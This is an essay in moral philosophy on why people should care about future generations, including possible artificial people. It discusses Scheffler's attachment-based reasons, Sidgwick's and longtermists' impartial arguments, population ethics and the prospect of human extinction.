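# Impartial, partial and self-interested reasons to care about future people, including artificial people

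## The question and the three kinds of reason

Intergenerational ethics is the part of moral philosophy about relations between people who live at different times. Much of its literature concerns duties, such as how much the living must give up for those who come later. A more basic question is why people alive now should care at all about people they will never meet. The impartial answer is that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, so future happiness and suffering give everybody a reason to act. Other philosophers give a partial answer, which starts from attachments people already have, such as to a tradition or to humanity. A more sceptical view is that these attachments come down to self-interest, since much of what people do would lose its point if nobody came after them.

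Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, defends the answer from attachment. He first presented it at length in lectures at Oxford, which Wilkinson (2016) reported on in *Not content with temporal parochialism*. In the lectures, Scheffler complained that people have learned to care about strangers on the other side of the planet while growing more isolated from their own ancestors and descendants. In the book that followed, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argued that some of the strongest reasons to care about humanity's future depend on what people already value and want to preserve. He calls these reasons attachment-based and sorts them into reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. He contrasts them with beneficence, which means doing good to others because it is good for them.

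In a case adapted from Scheffler's examples in *The Afterlife* (2012), an engineer spends the last fifteen years of her career on a way to brace bridges against earthquakes. Testing will take decades, and the next earthquake strong enough to threaten the bridges may be a century away. She expects to die before the technique saves anyone. She still works hard on it, and she would be upset to learn that her successors were going to scrap the programme.

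She has put fifteen years into this, and part of the explanation may be that her life will have gone worse if it comes to nothing. That is a prudential reason, one based on the agent's own good.

Or the explanation may be what she values. Older engineers taught her the profession, and she thinks it is a fine thing and wants it to keep doing well. She feels something similar about humanity. Neither the profession nor humanity is part of her welfare, but they are *her* profession and *her* species, and someone without those ties would not have quite the same reason. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative when it depends on the agent's relation to what is at stake.

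Another reason is that people who would otherwise die on a collapsing bridge will survive, which is good whoever brings it about. This kind of reason is impartial, or agent-neutral, meaning that anyone has it, whatever their ties, because of the good or harm at stake.

The engineer can have all of these reasons at once, and probably does. What needs care is how to tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces the usual method to Thomas Nagel, who in 1970 wrote each reason as a general principle, with *p* for the person who has the reason and *A* for the act or event it favours. In that form the engineer's reasons look like this:

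- For all *p* and *A*: if *A* will save someone's life, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- For all *p* and *A*: if *A* will sustain a practice that *p* values, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- For all *p* and *A*: if *A* will make *p*'s own life go better, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The principles about valued practices and about one's own life are agent-relative because *p* appears in their conditions, whereas in the principle about saving lives it appears only after the "then". Derek Parfit introduced the current names in 1984. Philip Pettit later made nearly the same distinction without using general principles. For him, a reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it fully without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it. His examples are that the agent promised to do the thing, that it is in the agent's interest, and that it would benefit the agent's children.

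Only one of Pettit's examples concerns self-interest. Egoism, the theory that people have reason to do just what promotes their own welfare, is an agent-relative theory, but most agent-relative reasons have nothing to do with egoism. So a choice between "impartial" and "merely prudential" leaves out the engineer's loyalty to her profession.

Wilkinson remarked that if many of the things important to people now depend on humanity continuing, "we may have entirely selfish reasons to care for the distant future." That doesn't follow. The things that depend on later people may include an engineer's profession or the safety of strangers, and she can care about those without treating them as parts of her own good. The conclusion needs a further premise, that whatever matters to a person matters as a benefit to that person, and this premise would also make a parent's grief for a child selfish.

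### Two tests

The encyclopedia's example suggests a way to pick out impartial reasons. If I have reason to phone a friend because the call will make someone happy, I have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would be just as pleased. If my reason depends on her being *my friend*, it doesn't extend to the stranger. For the engineer, we can vary who acts and ask whether a stranger with no ties would have the same reason. Imagine a retired pharmacist on another continent, with no interest in bridges, who could keep the programme going by signing a form. The lives at stake give her the same reason to sign as they give the engineer to work, even though the engineer is far better placed to help. The pharmacist doesn't share the engineer's reason of professional loyalty.

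Moral particularists would object to the test. They hold that a consideration can be a reason in one situation but not in another, so some feature of the pharmacist's life unrelated to ties might cancel the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that particularists would then have to count every reason as agent-relative on Parfit's version of the distinction. The test can still be useful if we ask whether the difference between the two people comes from their ties.

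A more serious difficulty is that a partial reason can look impartial when everybody has the tie. Loyalty to the species is such a reason, since all human beings belong to humanity and any human stranger will share the engineer's loyalty. It is still partial because it can't be stated without Pettit's pronoun. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, repeats a passage that Scheffler quotes with approval, in which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett says he wants there to go on being animals "descended from members of my species", and the word "my" is essential to his reason. Testing a reason like Bennett's requires a stranger from outside the species, such as an intelligent alien, who could see that extinction would be terrible for human beings and have an impartial reason to prevent it without having Bennett's reason.

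The other test separates prudential reasons from the rest by considering whether a reason would survive if the agent's own good were secure in some other way. Scheffler uses something close to this in *The Afterlife*. He imagines that humanity has become infertile and that the last generation is growing old. An objector says that people would find this catastrophic only because nobody would be left to look after them. Scheffler replies by supposing that they have robots programmed to care for them. If the objector were right, people could then face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths, and Scheffler finds that incredible. His only evidence for this is the reaction he expects his readers to share.

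The robots also provide only comfort, and a person's good may include more than that. Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who reviewed the 2018 book, thinks it natural to say that people have a self-interested reason to live *valuable* lives, and a robot nurse doesn't make a life valuable. A fair test of the engineer's reason has to be stricter. Suppose her employer offers to move her to another project that is just as absorbing and certain to succeed while she is alive. Her life as a whole will go exactly as well, but the bridge programme will lapse. If her reason was purely prudential, she can accept and, as far as that reason goes, has nothing to regret. If she thinks there is still some reason to build the bridges, then her original reason was not purely about her own good.

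How useful this test is depends on what counts as a person's good. On some theories, getting what you want benefits you even if it happens after your death. On the broadest form of such a theory, the lapse of the bridge programme makes the engineer's life worse simply because she wanted it to continue, so no substitute can secure her good "in some other way". That is a reason to doubt the broad theory as an account of self-interest, though it doesn't refute it. On narrower theories, the two tests sort her reasons clearly. Concern for the lives saved passes both tests, concern for how her own life goes fails both, and loyalty to the profession fails the stranger test but passes the test of the substitute project.

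### Valuing a thing and believing it valuable

Scheffler distinguishes valuing a thing from merely believing that it is valuable. Valuing includes the belief, along with a susceptibility to various emotions about the thing, a tendency to feel that those emotions are appropriate, and a disposition to treat facts about the thing as reasons for action. The engineer values her work on the bridges in this sense. She is anxious when their funding is in doubt and thinks her anxiety appropriate, and when she hears that a test rig has failed, she takes that as a reason to go in on a Sunday. She presumably also believes that Bulgarian military history is worth somebody's time, but she doesn't value it herself. She would agree that the loss of a historian's archive was a pity, but she wouldn't be anxious about it or see it as a reason to do anything.

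Scheffler adds that there is almost a conceptual link between valuing something and wanting it to last. He calls this a conservative side of valuing, though not in the political sense, and his case for concern about the future relies heavily on it. If valuing her profession partly means wanting it to continue, then the engineer has a stake in people who will practise it after her death, even if she hasn't worked out how good or bad the future will be overall.

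The distinction also keeps loyalty separate from impartial concern. If believing that bridge engineering is valuable were enough to give a person the engineer's reason, the pharmacist would have that reason too once she believed it.

### Why "generations"

Scheffler deliberately uses the word *generations* when he asks about future people. In the passages that Crocker quotes from the 2018 book, he says that we think of future people as standing in a temporal and causal order, not as an unstructured group. Each generation is produced "in the familiar way" by the one before it. The same chain produced us, and future people are our successors in it. He doesn't mean anyone's own bloodline, and he rejects as reductionist the idea that succession is only a matter of biological descent.

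He also leaves out people whose lives will overlap with ours. In *Motivating future-oriented actions*, a master's thesis on Scheffler's work, Westerink (2020) explains that Scheffler does this to exclude reasons that come from acquaintance. It is easy to explain why the engineer cares about her apprentice or her grandchildren's summers, but harder to explain why she would care about the people who will drive over the bridge a hundred years from now.

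The order of generations makes no difference in itself to impartial concern. If people with no connection to us were going to live on a distant planet, their suffering would matter as much as our successors' suffering, and anyone who could prevent it would have reason to. But the order matters a good deal to the engineer's attachment, because she learned from people who learned from others, and she hopes that someone will improve on her bracing and teach the improved version.

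Crocker doubts that the links in this chain have to be the familiar ones. He imagines that aliens abduct the residents of Kathmandu and raise their children without any knowledge of Earth. These children would still be a new generation in the ordinary biological sense. Crocker thinks we would have reasons of beneficence, and perhaps of love, to care about them, but we would lose the other reasons Scheffler describes because they would share none of our projects. His case suggests that Scheffler's appeal to "generations" depends largely on culture and comparatively little on birth. Scheffler can fairly reply that, in the actual world, new generations have always inherited culture from the people they were born to.

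### Caring, having reason to care, and owing

Discussions of future people often fail to distinguish what people care about, what they have reason to care about, and what they owe. The engineer's case shows how these differ. She may care a great deal whether the bracing carries her name, but have little reason to. She may have reason to care about bridges in a country she never thinks of. She owes it to the people who will use her bridges not to falsify a load test, whether or not she cares about them at the time.

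Scheffler's readers disagree about which of these questions he is answering. Greaves finds his account descriptive in one clear sense. A utilitarian argues that future people matter and concludes that they should matter to us, while Scheffler points out that they already matter to us. She worries that someone who reads him to learn why they should worry about future generations may end up asking why they should love humanity, which is nearly the same question. Hiller likewise reads Scheffler's earlier work as trying to convince people that they already value future humans. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in their review *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, think he offers real reasons, though not moral ones, and no theory of what anyone owes.

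Meijers and Wolters seem to have the better reading, though they add that on Scheffler's view people have these reasons in so far as they are *right* to value what they value. So describing the engineer's attachments doesn't settle what she has reason to do. Someone still has to show that the profession, or humanity, deserves the attachment.

A reason to care about future people also need not be an obligation, on the impartial view as much as on Scheffler's. As Greaves points out, a utilitarian can hold that everyone has a strong moral reason to protect future people without calling it an obligation. Some utilitarians take this position. A separate question, one of the central ones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, is whether living people can have duties of justice to people who don't yet exist.

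What people actually care about still matters in practice. Scheffler (2025), in *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, argues that a sense of obligation alone may be too weak to move enough people to deal with climate change or nuclear proliferation, and that their other reasons for caring can supply some of the missing motivation.

### People whom someone makes

The drivers on the engineer's bridge have all been human so far, but some future people might not be. Artificial people, in the sense used here, are possible beings who are built rather than conceived and who have whatever properties give a person moral status. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about which properties confer that status. Artificial people could be of very different kinds. An emulation would be software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain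 closely enough to carry on that person's memories and character. A robot raised among humans would not be based on a human brain, but it would grow up with a human language and a family's jokes. A new kind of software mind might have neither a human brain behind it nor a human upbringing, and its experience might be nothing like ours.

Human descent, human culture and moral status ordinarily come together, so nobody has to say which of them their concern depends on, but artificial beings could separate them. Suppose a robot that grew up in a human household is crossing the bridge when the earthquake comes. If the robot is a person, the engineer's bracing saves someone, and the impartial reason seems to apply in full. It is less clear whether her attachment to humanity extends to the robot, since it was not produced in what Scheffler calls the familiar way. Suppose instead that her whole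 profession passes to software that designs and maintains bridges superbly but has no experiences or interests. The software would be an artificial successor, something that carries on human activities after us, but it would not be a person. Her technique would survive, but nobody in the profession would benefit from its survival.

Scheffler discussed a similar case in a footnote to *The Afterlife*, where he asked whether a new species of nonhuman persons could make up for the loss of human beings. He wrote that if what matters is that someone shares our values and keeps up our ways of life, such persons might do just as well, and human beings without our values would be no help. He guessed that the new species would provide some consolation but would not seem as good as human survival, and that much would depend on what its members were like and how their history related to ours.

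## The impartial view that every future life counts equally

The engineer's impartial reason to keep working on her bracing was that it would save lives. Utilitarians explain concern about the future entirely by reasons like this one. They hold that one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare, added up over everyone affected. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) wrote that it would be arbitrary to leave any pleasure of any sentient being out of this sum. He added that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness" from a universal point of view. A utilitarian should therefore care about later people as much as about his contemporaries, except that he can be less sure how his actions will affect them, or whether they will exist at all.

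Sidgwick argues for the universal point of view by imagining a debate with an egoist. He admits that he has no argument against an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness. But if the egoist also claims that his happiness is good "from the point of view of the Universe", perhaps because nature designed him to seek it, he has to accept that the equal happiness of any other person is just as good. The argument only works on people who already think that happiness is good and not merely good *for* someone, but most people do think so when they see a stranger in pain.

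Sidgwick also holds that someone thinking about her own good as a whole has no reason to give next year less weight than today merely because it comes later. She can still prefer a pleasure this week because next year's is less certain. This principle doesn't tell her to care about anybody else, but if one person's happiness also counts for as much as another's, it is hard to see how the date of a life could matter.

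Suppose the engineer finds a flaw in one of her bolts that will kill one driver if she leaves it. On the impartial view, she should mind the death as much if it will come in a hundred and thirty years as if it will come in thirty. Someone may have replaced the bridge before the later date, but that only makes the death less likely. She may have friends who will still be driving in thirty years, but then she minds the earlier death more because of her attachment to them. Once she sets aside the odds and her own ties, the only difference left is the year. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley write in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of what happens doesn't depend on when it happens.

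Some economists give future welfare less weight just because it is in the future, which they call pure time preference. At a rate of one per cent a year, a death five hundred years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a death today. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) concede in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that their argument would fail at even a modest positive rate. They use a rate of zero, which they say almost all moral philosophers accept. Economists are more divided. The paper cites a survey of specialists in which 38 per cent agreed with a zero rate.

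Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism roughly as the view that making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks we now face. The impartial argument for it has four steps:

1. Welfare matters equally, whoever has it.
2. It also matters equally whenever the person lives.
3. Very many people may live after us.
4. What we do now can affect whether they live and how well.

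If all this is true, later people account for a large part of what is at stake in at least some of our choices. Greaves and MacAskill draw the stronger conclusion that impact on the far future is the *most important* feature of what we do today. To support it, they need estimates of how many future people there might be and how much difference we can make to them.

### The arithmetic

In her review of Scheffler's book, Greaves assumes 10^16 future people, a number she calls fairly conservative. It is what we get if ten billion people live in each century for a hundred million years. She then considers a change that makes all of them worse off by 0.00001 per cent, which is one part in ten million. The total loss is

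10^16 × 10^−7 = 10^9,

or as much welfare as a billion lives contain. A billion is roughly a tenth of the people who will be alive in the coming century, if the population stays near ten billion. So Greaves says that this tiny change is about as bad as an event that wipes out 10 per cent of that population, which is the share of humanity that she estimates died in the Black Death. She gets the same result for a rise of 0.00001 per cent in the chance of imminent extinction, since a one-in-ten-million chance of losing 10^16 lives is an expected loss of a billion.

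The arithmetic is right, but the loss of well-being and the risk of extinction raise different moral questions. One part in ten million of an eighty-year life is about four minutes. To accept the sum about well-being, we have to agree that four minutes lost by each of 10^16 people is as bad as the loss of a billion whole lives. Non-aggregationists disagree, because they think that when someone stands to lose a great deal, very small benefits to others are irrelevant to what we ought to do, however many people would get them. To accept the sum about extinction, we have to count it as a loss when people never exist.

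Greaves and MacAskill reply to the non-aggregationist with the case of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. His fighting makes only a tiny expected difference to any other particular person, but he may be required to fight because so much is at stake overall. They admit in a footnote that this example may not be close enough, because someone who spends money on the far future may be passing up a chance to save many identified people, and the Briton isn't.

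A different worry is that nobody can affect people so far in the future, since the effects of most actions become impossible to predict after a while. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, conditions the world tends to stay in once it enters them. Human extinction is an obvious one, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. If we can make extinction a little less likely, the effect won't fade.

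They estimate what this is worth by comparing different ways to spend $100. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives in the near future. For asteroids they start with a 1 in 150 million chance that one at least ten kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next century. They assume that such an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, and that early detection would cut that danger by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion. Multiplied out, $100 reduces the risk of extinction by about 3 parts in 10^19. How many lives that amounts to depends on how many people we expect to live later, and Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates:

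| Use of $100 | 10^24 future people | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 lives | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Safety of advanced AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The smallest estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives per century. It is one hundredth of the number Greaves used in her review. The largest estimate includes some chance that our descendants settle other star systems or that some of them are digital minds. Even a small probability of such a future raises the average enormously.

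On the smallest estimate, bednets do much better than asteroid detection and slightly better than preparing for pandemics. The case for asteroid detection, the best-measured example, therefore depends most on the future being enormous. Only AI safety still does better than bednets, and its figures have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on its cost-effectiveness. They assume a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which they consider highly conservative, and suppose that a billion dollars, carefully spent, would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes.

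The calculation also relies on expected value, which multiplies each possible gain by its probability. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one and the thousand will die. They consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail, though they tentatively conclude that it doesn't. An impartial person can refuse the gamble, because she can count every life equally and still reject expected value as a rule for dealing with tiny probabilities.

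### People who would not otherwise exist

The step about affecting *how* later people live raises the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose a government must choose between a strict climate law and cheap coal. The law would change which industries grow and where people move for work, and so who meets whom and when they have children. A child conceived even a month later grows from a different egg and sperm and is a different person. After a century and a half, almost no one alive would have existed under the other policy.

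The government chooses coal. In 2190, a woman named Ana lives in a city that floods every spring. Her life is harder than people's lives would have been under the strict law, but she is glad to be alive. The government does not seem to have made her worse off, because under the strict law she would never have been born. The same is true of nearly everyone else in her city, so it is hard to say whom the government has harmed.

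Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by their total welfare, can answer this easily. They compare how well people live under each policy, even if the people are different. Philosophers who think an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone in particular have a much harder time. Greaves and MacAskill argue against ignoring the benefits of acts that change who comes into existence. Most of the expected harm from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any serious policy will change who those people are. If that cancelled our obligations, concern for people's welfare might give today's societies no obligation to fight climate change, which Greaves and MacAskill think is clearly false.

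I think most readers will agree with them about climate. But the example shows only that we can have reason to prefer better-off people to *different*, worse-off people, not that we have reason to prefer that people exist at all.

### Making people happy and making happy people

The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson said in the 1970s that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On the total view, there is no deep difference between the two, because a new happy life adds to the good just as extra happiness in an existing life does. Sidgwick accepted this and held that utilitarians should want the population to grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, even if the average falls.

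Person-affecting views are closer to Narveson's remark. In their simplest form, they hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out early, the deaths of the last people may be terrible for them. But the people who would have come later never exist, so their absence is worse for nobody.

An example Parfit gave in 1984 shows how far apart these views are. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors could rebuild a civilisation that might last a very long time.

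Suppose that the world has eight billion people and that the survivors of a war would have 10^16 descendants. The war with survivors kills 7.92 billion people. The war that kills everyone adds 80 million deaths and prevents all the future lives. On the total view, if those future lives would be good, this additional loss is greater than the loss from the first war, as Parfit claims, by a factor of more than a million. On the simple person-affecting view, the additional loss is only the 80 million deaths, about a hundredth of the loss from the first war.

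Both views are impartial. The person-affecting theorist doesn't favour her friends or her country, and she can care about the pain of a stranger in 2190 as much as her neighbour's. The retired pharmacist from the last section, who has no ties to the bridge programme, would have the same reasons as anyone else on either view. The two sides disagree about whether failing to create someone deprives anyone of anything. Impartiality means not favouring some of the people whose welfare counts over others, which leaves open whether the welfare of people who might never exist counts.

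Each view has serious problems. If we add up welfare as Sidgwick does, a population of a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each is better than one of ten billion with a welfare of 80 each, because its total welfare is a trillion rather than 800 billion. Parfit called conclusions of this kind repugnant. Sidgwick conceded that his formula has "a certain air of absurdity", but he attributed this to its false precision rather than to what it recommends.

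The simple person-affecting view has trouble with Ana's case, and more trouble explaining the reason not to create a miserable life. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will have a short life of constant pain. If they don't conceive, the child won't exist and so won't be better off. Yet the pain is surely a strong reason not to have the child. A person-affecting theorist can add that future misery counts against creating someone, but then she has to explain why future happiness doesn't count in favour of it.

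Some versions handle Ana's case better. On a wide person-affecting view, we match people in one outcome with different people in the other and compare each pair. Ana is then worse off than the person we match her with, so cheap coal made things worse. Such a view can still be neutral about extinction.

The total view implies that extinction would be bad only if we assume that future lives will, on average, be worth living. Sidgwick defends this assumption by pointing out that most people act as if death were one of the worst evils for themselves and those they love. That is weak evidence, because people can dread death without having more pleasure than pain in their lives.

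Greaves and MacAskill accept that their case for preventing extinction may depend on a controversial view about population. That is partly why they discuss advanced AI. Some of the outcomes they fear, such as an authoritarian ruler using AI to hold power indefinitely, would leave a large population in place. Improving that population's welfare is worthwhile on the total view and on wide person-affecting views, even if the future as a whole will be bad. Narrower views imply that the welfare of two populations made up of different people can't be compared, which is why Greaves and MacAskill reject them as implausible.

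### Duty and sympathy

Scheffler's main complaints about the broadly utilitarian approach to future people are that it makes our reasons to care about them look like matters of moral duty only, and that it relies on sympathy to motivate us, although we have many other feelings about the future.

Greaves thinks both complaints are overstated. She sees utilitarianism as first of all an axiology, a theory of which states of the world are better or worse. Most philosophers agree that everyone has some moral reason to promote what is good, even if other considerations can outweigh it. Together, these claims imply that we have moral reasons to protect future people. Calling those reasons duties is a further step, which scalar utilitarians never take because they rank actions from better to worse without drawing a line between right and wrong.

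She is right that the view doesn't have to be about duty, but some of its best-known defenders, including Greaves, do make it about duty. In the 2021 paper, she and MacAskill argue that we *ought* to choose options that are close to the best for the far future. Their argument is aimed at people who aren't utilitarians. They say that when an enormous amount of good is at stake, and achieving it would require neither a serious wrong nor a very large personal sacrifice, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best. They think many decisions about charity and careers are like this. So Scheffler's complaint is a fair objection to that argument, but not to the impartial view in general.

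Part of the complaint also applies to the weaker version. Greaves grants that all the utilitarian's reasons are moral, even those that aren't duties. If the engineer also has nonmoral reasons to care about later people, an account that includes only the utilitarian's reasons is incomplete. Greaves doubts that Scheffler has found any such reasons, except perhaps prudential ones.

Sidgwick supports Greaves on sympathy. He says explicitly that universal benevolence need not be the only right motive or always the best one. If people do more good when they act from love of their work or their families, utilitarians should prefer that they have those motives. He even defends pursuing ideals for their own sake, partly because pursuing them disinterestedly brings happiness. A utilitarian can therefore be glad that the engineer loves her profession.

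But he would be delighted for a reason she might not share. On Sidgwick's account, we should encourage her love of engineering because engineers who feel it do more good. If a colder attitude produced better bridges and happier people, we should encourage that instead. Scheffler thinks her attachment can itself give her a reason to keep the profession going. The utilitarian can easily accommodate her *motive*, but he hasn't accepted that it is a source of reasons, and that claim is the more important part of Scheffler's complaint.

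Greaves suggests a way to reconcile them. Perhaps future people matter, and we love humanity because we are decent enough to recognise that they do. This may be true of some people who came to care about the future by reading utilitarians. It is unlikely to be true of the engineer, who learned to love her profession from older engineers who probably never thought about the total welfare of future people while teaching her.

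In his Oxford lectures, Scheffler also saw no obvious reason why an axiology should motivate us, even if philosophers agreed on how to rank populations of different sizes, which they don't. An impartial theorist can fairly reply that we don't need a complete ranking to know that it is bad for future people to suffer, since the total view and any sensible person-affecting view agree about that. The reply doesn't work as well for extinction. The engineer can be appalled by the thought that there will be no more people, even if she hasn't chosen between the two views. If all her reasons were impartial, she would have to choose before she could know whether the absence of later generations was bad.

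## What the prospect of human extinction shows about our concern

In *The Afterlife*, two lectures he gave at Berkeley in March 2012, Scheffler asks his audience to suppose that they will live to a normal age but know that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects most people to react with what he calls "profound dismay". He predicts that few would be indifferent because they won't be there to see it. He also thinks few would consult a theory of population, or weigh the joy that the collision will end against the torture and genocide that it will also end, before deciding how to feel.

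Scheffler admits that his title is a tease. He doesn't believe in life after death, and by "afterlife", or "collective afterlife", he means other people living on after one's own death. He speaks mainly for people who share his disbelief.

A person can't experience an asteroid collision that happens after her death, so if it matters to her, she cares about more than her own experiences. She will feel dread beforehand, but as Scheffler points out, dread has to be about something, and she wouldn't dread the collision if it didn't already matter to her.

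### From the asteroid to infertility

People's horror at an asteroid that would kill everyone is a poor guide to how they feel about humanity, because the asteroid would also kill the people they love. A father would be horrified if it were going to kill only his two daughters, so his horror at human extinction might be entirely about them.

To remove this complication, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still live a normal lifespan, and humanity will end when the last of them dies. The father no longer has to fear that his daughters will die early. He has no other particular victims to grieve for either, since the people who would have come later will never exist. If the news still horrifies him, his concern must extend beyond the people he loves.

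Infertility would also cause other losses. Some traditions and communities would die out sooner, and Scheffler accepts that anyone attached to one would have a particular loss to mourn. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, adds the people who hoped to have children and had already turned down jobs, saved money or chosen a partner with children in mind. Teachers, paediatricians and youth coaches would lose the work they had expected to do. Much of the grief in an infertile world would be about losses like these, but Scheffler claims that some of it would be about the end of humanity itself.

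In James's Britain, people become listless and depressed, and more of them kill themselves. They lose interest even in sex, so the government opens pornography shops in the hope that fertility will return. Scheffler finds the general picture believable, though he gives novelists no special authority on the matter. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that the breakdown in James's plot also has a more selfish cause: people hoard goods because nobody younger will look after them in old age. In Cuarón's film, the factions go on fighting even after a woman finally gives birth.

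### What would lose its point

Scheffler calls his central assumption the afterlife conjecture. It says that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, stop seeing reasons to take part in them, and become emotionally detached from them. He stipulates this and doesn't try to prove it. The activities he has in mind include:

- research and engineering with distant goals or long-lasting benefits, such as the search for a cure for cancer
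- art and scholarship that people produce for an imagined audience
- efforts to carry on a tradition
- efforts to help a nation or community survive and flourish

Scheffler adds that people who knew about the asteroid would be less inclined to have children, who would die within thirty days of their parents. He is less sure that people would lose interest in reading, music, food and sex. James's characters do, and Scheffler wonders whether our idea of a good life assumes a place in a chain of generations. If it does, we can't be sure that even an excellent meal would be as rewarding.

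The engineer's work on bracing would probably be among the first projects abandoned if people expected humanity to go extinct, because nobody could then achieve its goal. Scheffler agrees that this is unsurprising, but he is interested in why the prospect of her own death doesn't have the same effect. She has always expected to die before the bracing saves anyone, and she works on it anyway.

Some things would still matter. A man with kidney stones would want the pain to stop whether or not there would be people in two hundred years. Friendship would probably survive, and people might value it more as a source of comfort, although friends usually share other interests, many of which would have lost their appeal. Someone who wants to put a hotel on a Monopoly square has no reason to stop wanting it when she hears about the infertility, because the hotel never mattered outside the game. But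 people may play games as a break from things that really matter, and Scheffler isn't sure they would still want that break if so little mattered. The collective afterlife would also still matter, since its absence is what would upset people.

Humanity will certainly die out one day, yet almost nobody is demoralised by this, which is a difficulty for the conjecture. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were coming soon after his own death. People seem to need humanity to last long after they die, but not forever. Scheffler isn't sure they have a reason for this, and he guesses that we don't know how to fit billions of years into our everyday judgments about what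 matters.

### Believing in a future and having one

The afterlife conjecture is a claim about attitudes. Scheffler separates three theses about how what matters depends on the collective afterlife:

- The attitudinal thesis says that many things would matter less to us if we lost confidence that people will live on after us.
- The evaluative thesis says that these things are valuable only if people will in fact live on.
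- The justificatory thesis says that we have good reason to let these things matter to us only if people will in fact live on.

If the conjecture is true, it directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. To connect it with the other theses, Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being who offers to make things matter to us again. Suppose the engineer has lost interest in her bridges because of the infertility. The being can make people fertile again and tell her so, or it can give her a drug that makes her falsely believe this has happened. The drug would send her back to work as keenly as before, but Scheffler expects her to consider it much the worse offer. Before taking it, she would think that her renewed enthusiasm would be a mistake, because nobody would need the bridges. So she already accepts that the value of her work depends on whether later people exist, regardless of whether she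 believes they will.

Scheffler acknowledges that people who lost confidence in the value of their work because humanity faced extinction could be mistaken. He finds this implausible for an engineer working on bridges or a cancer researcher, but he is less sure about less practical work. A historian who lost confidence in his planned research on Bulgarian military history might be mistaken, because the research was as valuable as ever, or he might have discovered how much its value had depended on human history continuing. Scheffler is tempted to call it a discovery, but he has no argument that rules out a mistake.

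The lectures appeared in 2013 as *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies from four philosophers. One of them, Susan Wolf, thinks this reaction would be a mistake. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she grants that the approach of extinction would disorient people at first, but sees no good reason why they shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They could still make beautiful things and help each other. If the world were going to end in eighty years, Alvy would have plenty of time to use what he learned from his homework.

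Timmerman supports this side with the case of Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the organisers have banned photographs. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will still enjoy the sculpture just as much. If it is now worth less, the reason can't be that anyone will miss out on it, but would have to be something like nobody carrying on the tradition of sculpting. Timmerman thinks Alice would be misguided to value her work less for that reason, though he allows that reasonable people disagree. He seems right about this sculpture, but most sculptors hope their work will last, and few activities are as unconnected to the future as Alice's.

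Timmerman also argues that people could make up for what they lost. Suppose a young cancer researcher learns of the infertility and sees that her research will add less to the total value of her life than she expected. If she can restore that total by switching to something else, the infertility need not be bad for her overall. Timmerman thinks most people could manage this. Most jobs already serve people who are alive now, and the new situation would create others, for example for therapists. Nobody would have to save resources for later generations. Most importantly, more than a billion people were living in extreme poverty when he wrote, and he thinks someone with a moderate spare income could save hundreds of lives by giving it to the right charities.

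These are claims about how people *ought* to react, so they could be true even if most people would despair. But they depend partly on what people would do, because Timmerman assumes that society keeps working and that people have many years left. If Scheffler is right about the apathy and the decay of institutions, a sensible minority would find it hard to carry out their new projects, because even charities need people to keep working for them.

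People can also have reason to regret a loss for which they have been compensated. In another of Timmerman's cases, a family takes art classes for years to prepare for a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they would have had at the museum, but they are still right to be sorry about the Louvre. Timmerman thinks people in an infertile world could be in the same position, since they would have lost things they had built their lives around. The cancer researcher might find equally worthwhile work and still regret that nobody will need a cure.

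### The Ponzi scheme

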